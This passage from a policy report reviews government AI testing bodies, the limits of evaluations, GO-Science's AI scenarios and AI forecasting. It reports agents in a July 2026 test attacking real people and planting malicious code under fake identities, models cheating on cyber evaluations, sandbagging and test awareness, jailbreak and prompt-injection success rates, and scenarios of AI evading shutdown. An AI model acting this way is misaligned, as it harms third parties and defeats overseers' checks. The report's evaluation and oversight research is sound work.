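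As of December 2025, AISI had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested, using methods that worked across many kinds of harmful request. More capable models were not much harder to attack (the R² between capability and robustness was 0.097), and AISI concluded that protection depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into it.

### CAISI and its agreements

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside NIST, the federal measurement and standards agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become CAISI and serve as industry's main point of contact in the US government (NIST (2025)). In autumn 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with Trump's preferred term. Most of its published work carries the older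 name.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements in August 2024. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. The agreements cover testing before and after release, joint research and work in classified settings. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models.

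Developers often give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which CAISI convenes. Judging whether an answer about a weapon is correct may take knowledge that only a defence or energy agency has. The taskforce is sensible for a small centre because CAISI does not have to hire experts in every field.

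The public has seen more of CAISI's work on Chinese models than on American ones. In September 2025 it published a comparison of several DeepSeek models with American models. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. When testers used a common technique for evading safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%. CAISI has since published assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

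Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, so CAISI can test them without an agreement and has no partner's secrets to protect, which probably explains some of the imbalance. But CAISI belongs to a government that wants American AI to win, and NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* noted that CAISI has revealed little about how it evaluates models. Joint work with another government offers some reassurance. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI together tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks.

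That same month NIST launched AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that grades models in selected areas using data their developers have not seen (Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Secrecy matters because a developer can train a model on a widely available test, deliberately or by accident, which raises its score without a matching improvement in ability.

CAISI follows the same principle in its partnership with the company Scale AI. Their first product, published in October 2026, was DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or bad purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They were typically about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use, and the researchers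 found no sign that the models weighed the risk of an answer against its benefit.

### Other countries' institutes

The EU AI Office has the strongest legal position of any of these bodies because it can demand access to a model. It also has regulatory work to do, and it buys some of its technical expertise from outside. In 2025 it put out a tender worth about €9 million for help assessing risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

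Most of the Asian institutes are attached to existing technical organisations. Japan set up its institute within the Information-technology Promotion Agency in 2024. South Korea opened one at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute later that year, and Singapore gave the role to a centre at Nanyang Technological University. These institutes can contribute local expertise and knowledge of local languages, but they have less influence over American developers than the US government does. Germany has worked more directly with Britain, and the two governments issued a joint statement on advanced AI safety and security in June 2026.

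Most of these governments belong to an international network that the United States launched in San Francisco in November 2024. It was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare methods and run joint tests. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which covered nine languages, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The aim was more to find problems with the tests than to rank the models.

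The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 to work on shared good practice. This is useful because a Korean official can make little use of a British result without knowing how AISI obtained it. But the network cannot require developers to take part in tests, and sharing methods does not give members access to unreleased models.

### Why a low score can mislead

A high score on a well-made test shows that a model can do the task, but a low score is harder to interpret because the testers may have failed to bring out an ability the model has.

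One common reason is that they stopped too early. Language models process text in small units called tokens. Evaluators usually cap how many an agent can use on each task, which keeps tests affordable and comparable. AISI explained in March 2026 that these caps were fairly harmless until recently, because most models got stuck early and gained little from more tokens.

Newer models keep making progress on a task when they are given more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports how raising the token limit affected a strict version of the time horizon, the length of cyber task that a model completes 80% of the time. The horizon for frontier models was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The larger budget also made recent progress look about 60% faster. Officials who saw only the results from the smaller budget would have underestimated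 both what the models could do and how quickly they were improving.

Longer tasks suffer most from a cap. Across 78 of AISI's cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, the number of tokens an agent needed grew roughly in line with

tokens ∝ (human time)^a, with a between about 0.7 and 1.0

so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. AISI estimates that one of its cyber ranges would take an expert 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Extra computing does not help everywhere, though. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, perhaps because it had no good way to check its own answers.

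Public laboratories also have limited time for testing. A model's performance depends partly on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and organises its work. In one experiment, AISI's staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold of a leading model and raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. A laboratory that receives a model shortly before release may not have two weeks for this work, while criminals and customers can keep experimenting for months afterwards. AISI acknowledges that it may underestimate what models can do, because it does not always build a special scaffold and often cannot fine-tune a model (train it further).

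A model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to its ability. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviewed 6,390 records of agents at work and found refusals and faulty use of tools. If testers count a refusal as a failure, an able model looks weak. A model can also pass a test by cheating, without having the skill the test was meant to measure. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Reading the records helps with both problems, but one model's tests can produce thousands of them, some dozens of pages long.

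A test can also become too easy. Every frontier model that AISI tested in 2025 beat human experts at diagnosing failed experiments. The best model scored roughly 83%, almost 1.9 times the expert baseline of 44%, which leaves little room to measure further improvement. AISI could write harder questions, but experts already lose more than half the marks on the existing ones. At some point, comparing models with individual experts stops being informative, and testers need to find out what a model can achieve in practice.

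### Models that recognise a test

Even a generous test can fail if the model behaves differently because it detects the test. Researchers worry particularly about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Models can sandbag when told to, including some open-weight models several generations behind the frontier.

AISI has looked for models that deliberately underperform on tests without being told to, which is known as sandbagging. It used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records from past tests and found no model reasoning about an intention to underperform. In a few cases, though, models noticed they were being evaluated and acted differently. The search is reassuring about crude sandbagging, but the monitor could only read what the models wrote down, so it could have missed a model that held back without writing about it.

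Another method is to train a small program, called a probe, to recognise signs of deception in a model's internal activity. AISI's probes worked well on small models. When researchers moved to a larger model and a more complicated task, both the probes and the monitors that read the model's written reasoning became less accurate, perhaps because honest mistakes are more common on hard tasks. Probes also need access to the model's internal activity, which an ordinary programming interface does not provide.

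Making a test look like ordinary use is difficult. In April 2026 AISI placed an agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and tried to hide where it was. The agent still worked out that it was running at AISI and who one of its human operators was, and it pieced together when the institute had done some of its research.

### The July 2026 testing incident

The safest way to test an agent is to seal it off, but a sealed environment is less realistic and may restrict what the agent can do. For a cyber evaluation in July 2026, AISI gave the agents open internet access to make the test more realistic. It also disabled the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Seven models attempted a challenge on two simulated networks, with 122 runs in total.

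AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 runs. Agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of the model's 43 runs, and agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project using fake identities. One agent also left messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents used the accounts and materials it had left behind.

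The attack on the software project failed because a human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. AISI staff stopped the tests within about an hour of a security alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July, and nobody was monitoring the runs live for actions of this kind.

AISI contributed to the incident by giving some wrong instructions, which led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge by the intended route. These errors explain only part of the behaviour, because agents also overstepped in some runs where the instructions were adequate. The incident is strong evidence that testers can no longer assume a model will stay within the task. However, AISI could not establish when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, so their behaviour in the test is a weak guide to how they would behave outside one.

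AISI has since tightened its rules on internet access and begun introducing live monitoring, and it said it would ask METR for an independent review. It also used the episode to design further tests. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted similar attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did.

### What policy needs to know

Even an accurate measurement of a model's abilities may not be enough to guide a policy decision. A government deciding whether to pay for better disease surveillance, for example, wants to know whether a biological attack has become more likely. That depends on how many people would attempt one, whether they would use a model, how much it would help them, and whether existing defences would stop them. AISI's question sets cover only a small part of this, and the institute cautions that results from controlled tests may not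 carry over to the real world.

AISI's research on politics shows how far a model's test results can differ from its effects on people. In large experiments, AISI found that bigger models were better at changing people's political views in conversation. But when it compared people who researched political issues with AI and people who searched the internet themselves, both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, and the effects were almost the same size. The persuasion scores alone would have been an unreliable guide to whether voters were becoming easier to mislead. Other studies have reached different conclusions, so that question remains open.

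Studies that give people a real task come closer to what policymakers need. AISI has found that novices can succeed at difficult laboratory work with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The second finding does not establish that heavier use caused the success, because determined people may both ask more questions and work more carefully. Such studies need volunteers, laboratory space and time, so a government cannot repeat them for every new release.

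Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, told AP that there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world. Older methods checked only the result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, and could miss a serious mistake along the way.

### Budget and independence

CAISI has much less money than the job requires. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, though most of the leading developers are American. The Institute for Progress proposes at least $84 million a year, and the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, has recommended between $50 million and $100 million. Even $100 million is modest compared with the cost of training a frontier model. A larger budget would pay for the long test runs that AISI's research has shown to be necessary.

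CAISI has also had trouble with its leadership. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run it, and replaced him in less than a week. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Burns was still completing the hiring process when the department selected Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. NDTV cited reports that officials had forced Burns out because of his past at Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. A testing body needs people who have built frontier models, and most of them have worked for one of a few companies. If that history disqualifies them, the government will struggle to find anyone suitable.

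Fall resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*). CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

By then CAISI had also largely stopped publishing. In June, after reports that the administration had ordered a halt, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible. He argued in his letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026) that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models. The halt came as the administration was moving some cyber testing into a classified process under Executive Order 14409. Some secrecy is justified, since details of a model's dangerous abilities could help an attacker. But CAISI could withhold those details and still publish its methods and broad conclusions, much as AISI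 does.

AP reported in November that officials had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Supporters think the move could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. CAISI would benefit from more influence, as it was left out of Gold Eagle, the White House's July initiative on AI and cybersecurity. The Institute for Progress proposes a direct line to a senior official and also calls for more autonomy, which it considers more important than size. An informal arrangement guarantees neither the direct line nor the autonomy, and the Commerce Department can change CAISI's leadership and mission without asking Congress.

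AISI has had a steadier few years, but it also answers to ministers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* does not name the models behind its results, so readers cannot use it to compare developers. Elsewhere, AISI has named Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra when their behaviour was troubling. Developers have tolerated this so far, but any of them could stop giving AISI unreleased models after an unwelcome result.

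## Forecasts and scenarios in government planning

Many government decisions depend on the capabilities of AI models that don't exist yet and so can't be tested. A health ministry that signs a ten-year software contract, for example, relies on assumptions about what AI will be able to do long after today's models are obsolete. Forecasts and scenarios are the two main tools planners have for thinking about these future capabilities.

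A forecast gives the probability of a defined event, such as a 30% chance that a model will pass a particular test by the end of 2027. A scenario describes a possible future in some detail without assigning it a probability.

Because a forecast has a number and a date, anyone can check it later. One common check is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. Someone who gave a 10% chance to an event that happened scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and someone who gave it 60% scores 0.16. By comparing scores over many questions, a government can learn whose forecasts to trust.

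A forecast also helps with budgets. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth buying when

p > C / L

where p is the probability of the loss. A £10 million programme that would prevent a £1 billion loss pays for itself if the loss is more than 1% likely.

Forecasts are less useful when nobody has thought to ask the right question. A scenario follows the consequences of a change through the economy and public services, so it can expose an assumption that a plan depends on. It can't be used to work out how much the Treasury should spend, though, and a vivid scenario can seem more likely than it is.

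### How GO-Science built its scenarios

The best-documented government example is *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), by the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which supports the government's chief scientific adviser. GO-Science worked with AISI and the science ministry to update scenarios it first developed in 2023.

For the original set, GO-Science consulted more than 70 experts and picked five "critical uncertainties", very important factors that nobody could predict well. They were capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. The team defined two plausible extremes for each, which gave 32 combinations. It then compared the outcomes in pairs and discarded combinations containing outcomes that made no sense together. That left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

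The 2026 update uses six uncertainties, because reviewers thought the first set had confused how widely people use AI with how it affects jobs. Taking two extremes for each uncertainty would give 64 combinations, but GO-Science seems to have adapted the existing five scenarios rather than eliminating combinations again. It rewrote all the evidence and narratives, and scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty.

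| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These scores come from the narratives, and the accompanying charts differ slightly in places. Even a capability score of 1, the lowest, describes systems substantially better than those of mid-2026.

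In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because computing power and good data run short. AI writes nearly all code but still needs people for open-ended work, and a fall in the market value of AI companies reduces growth. Adoption is about as fast as electrification was in the early twentieth century.

In the Open Frontier scenario, AI has the same level of capability, but models that anyone can download have nearly caught up with private ones. Businesses and criminals both get cheap AI. Operators occasionally lose control of systems, which then gather resources and evade shutdown.

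The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios also have the same AI capability, with AI matching an average person at most cognitive tasks and completing projects that would take an experienced worker a month or more. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most work, many new jobs appear and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate, firms automate most remote work, and only half of the people they replace find new jobs. Unemployment rises to recession levels, and much of the profit goes abroad.

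In Take-Off, AI that does its own research outperforms experts at almost all cognitive tasks from 2029. The leading system has picked up hidden goals during training and controls critical infrastructure. Its American operators dismiss the warning signs because China is close behind.

The middle two scenarios are the most useful in the set because, even with a perfect forecast of capability, the Treasury would not know which of those two economies to expect.

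### No likelihoods and no British policy

GO-Science declined to estimate how likely each scenario is. It argues that the future of AI involves deep uncertainty, in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and that more data or better calculation cannot resolve this. It also expects the future to mix elements of several scenarios, or to move from one to another, so a probability for each would be hard to interpret.

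Because the five scenarios have no probabilities attached, readers have to judge for themselves how likely each one is. They have no reason to give the scenarios equal weight, since the experts chose them for variety. If they weight them unequally, they are making a private forecast that colleagues can't examine.

GO-Science also left any response by the British government out of the scenarios, because officials use them to test policies and could not do so with a scenario in which ministers had already solved the problem. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), the first version, called it implausible that the government would do nothing until 2030. Leaving out its response makes the scenarios more pessimistic than a forecast would be, so it would be a mistake to quote Transformation Economy as the government's expectation for jobs.

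### Testing one policy against all five

GO-Science asks officials to work out how they would meet their objectives in each scenario, where their plan would fail, and what they would need to monitor to tell which scenario was developing. Officials could, for example, apply these questions to a hypothetical Department for Work and Pensions scheme, funded by income tax, to retrain laid-off office workers for other office jobs.

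In Slow Burn, the scheme is affordable. Job losses stay mostly among junior staff in fields such as software, customer service and accountancy, though many who change careers earn less. In Open Frontier, more people apply, including some middle managers from finance and professional services, and most still find work. The scheme does best in Augmented Growth, where firms need people to install and supervise AI, as long as the courses keep up with the technology.

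The training scheme fails in the Transformation Economy scenario. The new jobs there depend on manual skill, physical presence or human contact, so the scheme would train people for work that no longer exists. Income tax receipts also fall as welfare costs rise, so the money runs out when demand is highest. The Take-Off scenario has the same problem with jobs on a larger scale, although the economy grows quickly and owners of capital get richer.

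The exercise suggests that the department could add courses for care work and skilled trades, and find funding that does not depend on wages. It should also watch entry-level hiring, which collapses in both of the scenarios where the scheme fails. Entry-level hiring is already an ambiguous signal. GO-Science notes that hiring has slowed more for entry-level jobs and for jobs more exposed to AI, but that there is little robust evidence that AI is the cause.

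The health department has run such an exercise. It assumed that AI would be highly capable and used only the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios, which it extended further into the future. By leaving out both scenarios in which progress slows, the department implicitly forecast that progress would not slow. It examined what each remaining scenario would mean for patients, staff, the care system and fairness, then interviewed clinicians, regulators and AI companies to check whether the results were credible. GO-Science's account of the exercise describes the method but does not mention any policy that changed as a result.

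GO-Science recommends two other exercises. In backcasting, officials describe the future they want and work backwards to the steps that would produce it. In the other, they add a shock to a scenario, such as the discovery that a safety check everyone trusted does not work. Planning for an AI emergency requires more, including crisis exercises with the people who would respond.

### How the 2023 scenarios have aged

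GO-Science wrote its first set of scenarios quickly, for the Bletchley summit. It dated the report January 2024 but published it in April 2025, when more than a year of the period it covered had passed.

Several of its general findings have held up. It predicted that a few large companies would dominate the frontier for some years, and they still do. It warned that more general models would be harder to evaluate, which AISI's experience has confirmed. It also said highly capable open models might emerge, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released one in January 2025.

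Later events have contradicted the AI Disappoints scenario more than any other. It described slow improvement and investors looking for the next big thing. Instead, capital spending by the largest technology firms more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, and ChatGPT grew from roughly 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to around 800 million in late 2025. GO-Science replaced the scenario with Slow Burn because it considered AI unlikely to conclusively disappoint, even if the highest capabilities take longer to arrive. It also lowered the capability score of the old AI Wild West scenario, now Open Frontier, from 3 to 1 because that scenario now represents a slowdown.

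The first set of scenarios was also deliberately biased. It excluded any largely benign future, which left five difficult ones. Augmented Growth is an attempt to correct this.

One part of the new set already looks out of date. Its lowest capability score for 2030 describes AI that supports scientific discovery but can't make breakthroughs on its own. In September 2026, three months after the report came out, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem and one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. Mathematics is only one field, and its answers are unusually easy to check, but Slow Burn's description of 2030 now looks too low for it.

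Nobody can score a scenario as right or wrong the way they can a forecast. GO-Science reports that departments use the scenarios widely and that demand for them is steady. A list of decisions that the scenarios changed would be better evidence that they are useful.

### Measuring the trend

Officials who want to know how fast AI is advancing usually consult METR's time horizon. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure because scores on ordinary benchmarks are a poor guide to how well AI does real work. They timed people with relevant expertise on each of a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and then had AI models attempt the same tasks.

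Models succeed less often as tasks get longer for people. METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

where t is the time the task takes a person, β is how steeply success falls off, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h the probability is exactly one half. A model with a horizon of one hour therefore finishes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, does better on shorter ones and worse on longer ones. The model itself may take much less than an hour.

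The horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months (196 days) from 2019 to 2025, according to METR (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the more recent doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest horizon among public models at up to 27 hours.

Small changes in the doubling time matter enormously to a government. If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, then after m months it is

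H = H₀ × 2^(m/d)

Suppose a ministry takes 18 months to consult on a policy, draft it and put it into effect. If the horizon starts at 27 hours and doubles every seven months, it grows by a factor of about 6 in that time, to about 160 hours, or roughly a month of full-time work. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 32, to about 860 hours, or five months of full-time work. GO-Science's June 2026 report quoted the seven-month figure. A policy team that planned around it could underestimate the horizon by a factor of more than five by the time its rules took effect, if the shorter doubling time proved correct.

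The calculation also suggests that the middle scenarios may be close. In Augmented Growth, AI completes month-long tasks by 2030. If METR's trend continued, AI would reach that task length around the middle of 2028 at the slower rate and by autumn 2027 at the faster one.

### What the trend leaves out

GO-Science warns against extrapolating from any single benchmark, and there are good reasons to take the warning seriously.

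The level of the time horizon is much less certain than its growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human task times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, but that a systematic error could make the horizons themselves too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. The growth rate could still be biased if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, and the data needed to check this are not public. Estimates for a single model can be very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

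METR's estimates also depend on the tasks it uses. Its estimate for the best model of February 2026 was about 12 hours. The November figure was 27 hours, but METR measured it on new and harder tasks, so the two aren't directly comparable. Comparing them anyway would give a doubling time of nearly eight months and suggest that progress had slowed.

Doublings also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the broader point that measures of AI ability, unlike thermometers, do not have units of equal size, so whether AI is "improving exponentially"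 depends partly on the measure.

METR's tasks also may not resemble real work. In the original set, a computer could check every answer, and few tasks penalized mistakes. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that because the tasks are contrived and the sample of human testers is small and biased, we can learn almost nothing about mass automation from the graph. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that succeeding half the time is a low bar, and that doing well on software tasks is not general intelligence.

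OpenAI's records support part of this criticism. According to *Research acceleration*, the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks in October 2026 that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That suggests a horizon of about three hours on the company's real work, roughly a ninth of METR's figure for public models. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring a training run to 25% for writing some kinds of code. The gap is wider at a stricter 80% success rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that estimates derived from METR's data are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's.

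But OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on those tasks in seven months, and nearly tripled it on tasks of four to eight hours. Performance on real work lags behind performance on the benchmark, but it is improving too.

AI is further behind on work that needs judgement. In one task in METR's November update, models designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes training easier. The time horizon is therefore important for a defence ministry worried about cyberattacks, but of very little use to an education ministry that wants to know when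 AI could replace teachers.

### The record of forecasters

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Many of the predictions came from LEAP, a panel that collects forecasts from AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting geopolitical events). Todd is a member of the panel, and he predicted faster progress than most.

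| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
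| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one in September 2026 |

Todd judges that superforecasters and the public were the least accurate and that AI experts did somewhat better. In his account, company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

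An earlier tournament had a similar result. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI experts whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters put the chance at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%. Google DeepMind's system reached that standard in July 2025.

Todd's scorecard probably exaggerates the pattern a little. He published it in October 2026, when a year-end forecast could already have proved too slow but not yet too fast. His own prediction that frontier companies would reach $225 billion in revenue by December may turn out to be too high.

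The best-known predictions about AI have done much worse, erring in the other direction by overestimating progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 of the most prominent. By August it had settled five, and only one, about a mathematics medal, was correct. The misses included Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's claim that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five is a tiny sample, and the site picks claims for their prominence.

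Hanania suggests in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that the two records are easier to reconcile when what AI can do is separated from what it does to society. People who predicted rapid technical progress have been right, but the large effects on growth and jobs have not yet appeared. Most forecasters on Todd's panel correctly expected little change in GDP or employment by now. Ministries need to know about both AI's capabilities and its social effects, and should not assume that someone who is good at predicting benchmark scores is also good at predicting unemployment.

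Even specialists struggle to predict the near future. Ajeya Cotra of METR gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best model's time horizon at the end of 2026, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Within weeks a new model had reached 12 hours, and she retracted the forecast as too low in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR's figure in November was up to 27 hours, close to her original median. The comparison is loose because the tasks were harder, but it suggests that forecasters can overcorrect.

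### Whether to plan around a date for AGI

The first argument against using AGI dates in government planning is that they have changed so much. Cotra's 2020 forecast, which became the most influential of its time, compared the computing power needed for AGI with the rate at which companies were acquiring it, and centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that most of her assumptions were sound but that the forecast was still about 20 years too late. An updated model in 2023 gave 2043, which now also looks late to many people in the field.

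In November 2026 some of the same circle moved their forecasts to within a year or two. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would probably come in 2027. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that such short timelines are still outliers, even among people who worry about AI taking over, and that much of the new alarm rests on a METR study whose best evidence Anthropic redacted. A ministry could not finish its plans if it rewrote them every time expert opinion shifted this much.

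GO-Science also advises officials not to fixate on AGI, because it has no agreed definition and AI could transform society well before reaching it. An attacker could use an AI model in a cyberattack on a hospital, for example, even if the model were bad at unrelated tasks such as writing novels. Some planners therefore prefer capability-based planning, which prepares for specific things AI might be able to do, regardless of when it becomes able to do them.

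These are good arguments against building a plan on one date, but weaker arguments against forecasting, because a government that refuses to forecast still acts on unstated assumptions about the future. If it signs a ten-year contract for human call-centre staff, it is assuming that AI won't do the job much more cheaply in year three. The American science committee that set general AI aside in 2016 acted on a forecast of "decades away". Because it wrote the forecast down, later officials could see that it was out of date.

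GO-Science also had to forecast, although it gives no odds for its five scenarios. It states as findings that capabilities will continue to increase and that systems close to human level are likely in some strategically important fields within a few years. The extremes it chose also reflect what its experts thought plausible for 2030. Officials can't check these forecasts as easily as they could check probabilities.

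A planner often does not need a precise forecast. In the earlier example, the £10 million programme is worth buying at any probability above 1%, so two advisers who put the chance at 5% and 40% would reach the same decision. Their disagreement matters only when the precaution is expensive enough for the threshold to fall between their estimates. A government should spend its money on better forecasts in those cases.

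*Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger thezvi, puts the chance of AI fully automating its own research in 2027 at somewhat under half. It considers a plan bad if it needs more time than that, or if it has no fallback should nothing dramatic happen in 2027. A department could apply this test by writing its assumptions into the plan, for example that public models will not reliably complete week-long projects before 2028, and by naming the official who has to reopen the plan if an assumption proves wrong.

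## Scientific advice from academies and expert panels

A minister who has a worrying test result and several conflicting forecasts may still not know what to conclude from them. Governments usually ask scientific advisers to work this out by reading the available research and reporting what it supports.

The usefulness of expert advice depends heavily on arrangements made before the experts start work. Those who set the question decide what it leaves out, and the choice of experts influences the answer. The experts also need a way to record disagreement, or they may settle on wording vague enough for everyone to sign. Even with good arrangements, most governments are free to ignore the advice.

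| Body | Who asks | Who picks the experts | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Office of Technology Assessment (1972–1995) | Committees of Congress | The office's staff | Nothing |
| US National Academies | Usually Congress or an agency, which pays | The academies | Nothing |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit | The chair picks writers; governments nominate advisers | Nothing |
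| UN scientific panel on AI | The General Assembly, though the panel can choose topics for short briefs | The secretary-general proposes, the General Assembly appoints | The panel presents its report at a UN meeting |
| EU scientific panel | The AI Office, or the panel itself | The European Commission | Nothing, but the Commission may investigate after an alert |
| Pentagon AI Futures Steering Committee | Congress | Congress listed most of the members by office | A report to Congress, partly public |
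| White House Super Intelligence Force | The president | The president | A report to the president |

### Assessment offices inside legislatures

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, partly because members disliked depending on the executive branch for technical facts. Committee chairs requested studies, and a board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, decided whether to approve them. OTA's staff did the research. For each study they recruited an advisory panel of experts and interested groups, who criticised drafts but did not have to endorse the result.

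The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) normally set out several possible policies and the likely consequences of each, without recommending one, so members of both parties could cite the same report. It published about 750 reports, including a 1985 study of information technology research with a case study on AI.

Many of OTA's studies took more than a year, and critics complained that they arrived after the debates they were meant to inform. Some Republicans also thought OTA was biased, particularly after its sceptical work on Ronald Reagan's missile-defence plans. Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 elections and stopped the office's funding the next year. OTA then cost roughly $20 million a year, about twice CAISI's current budget even before adjusting for inflation.

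Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could revive OTA by funding it. The law also lets OTA's board subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote. A revived OTA could in principle demand the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report, although a board split evenly between the parties would need votes from both.

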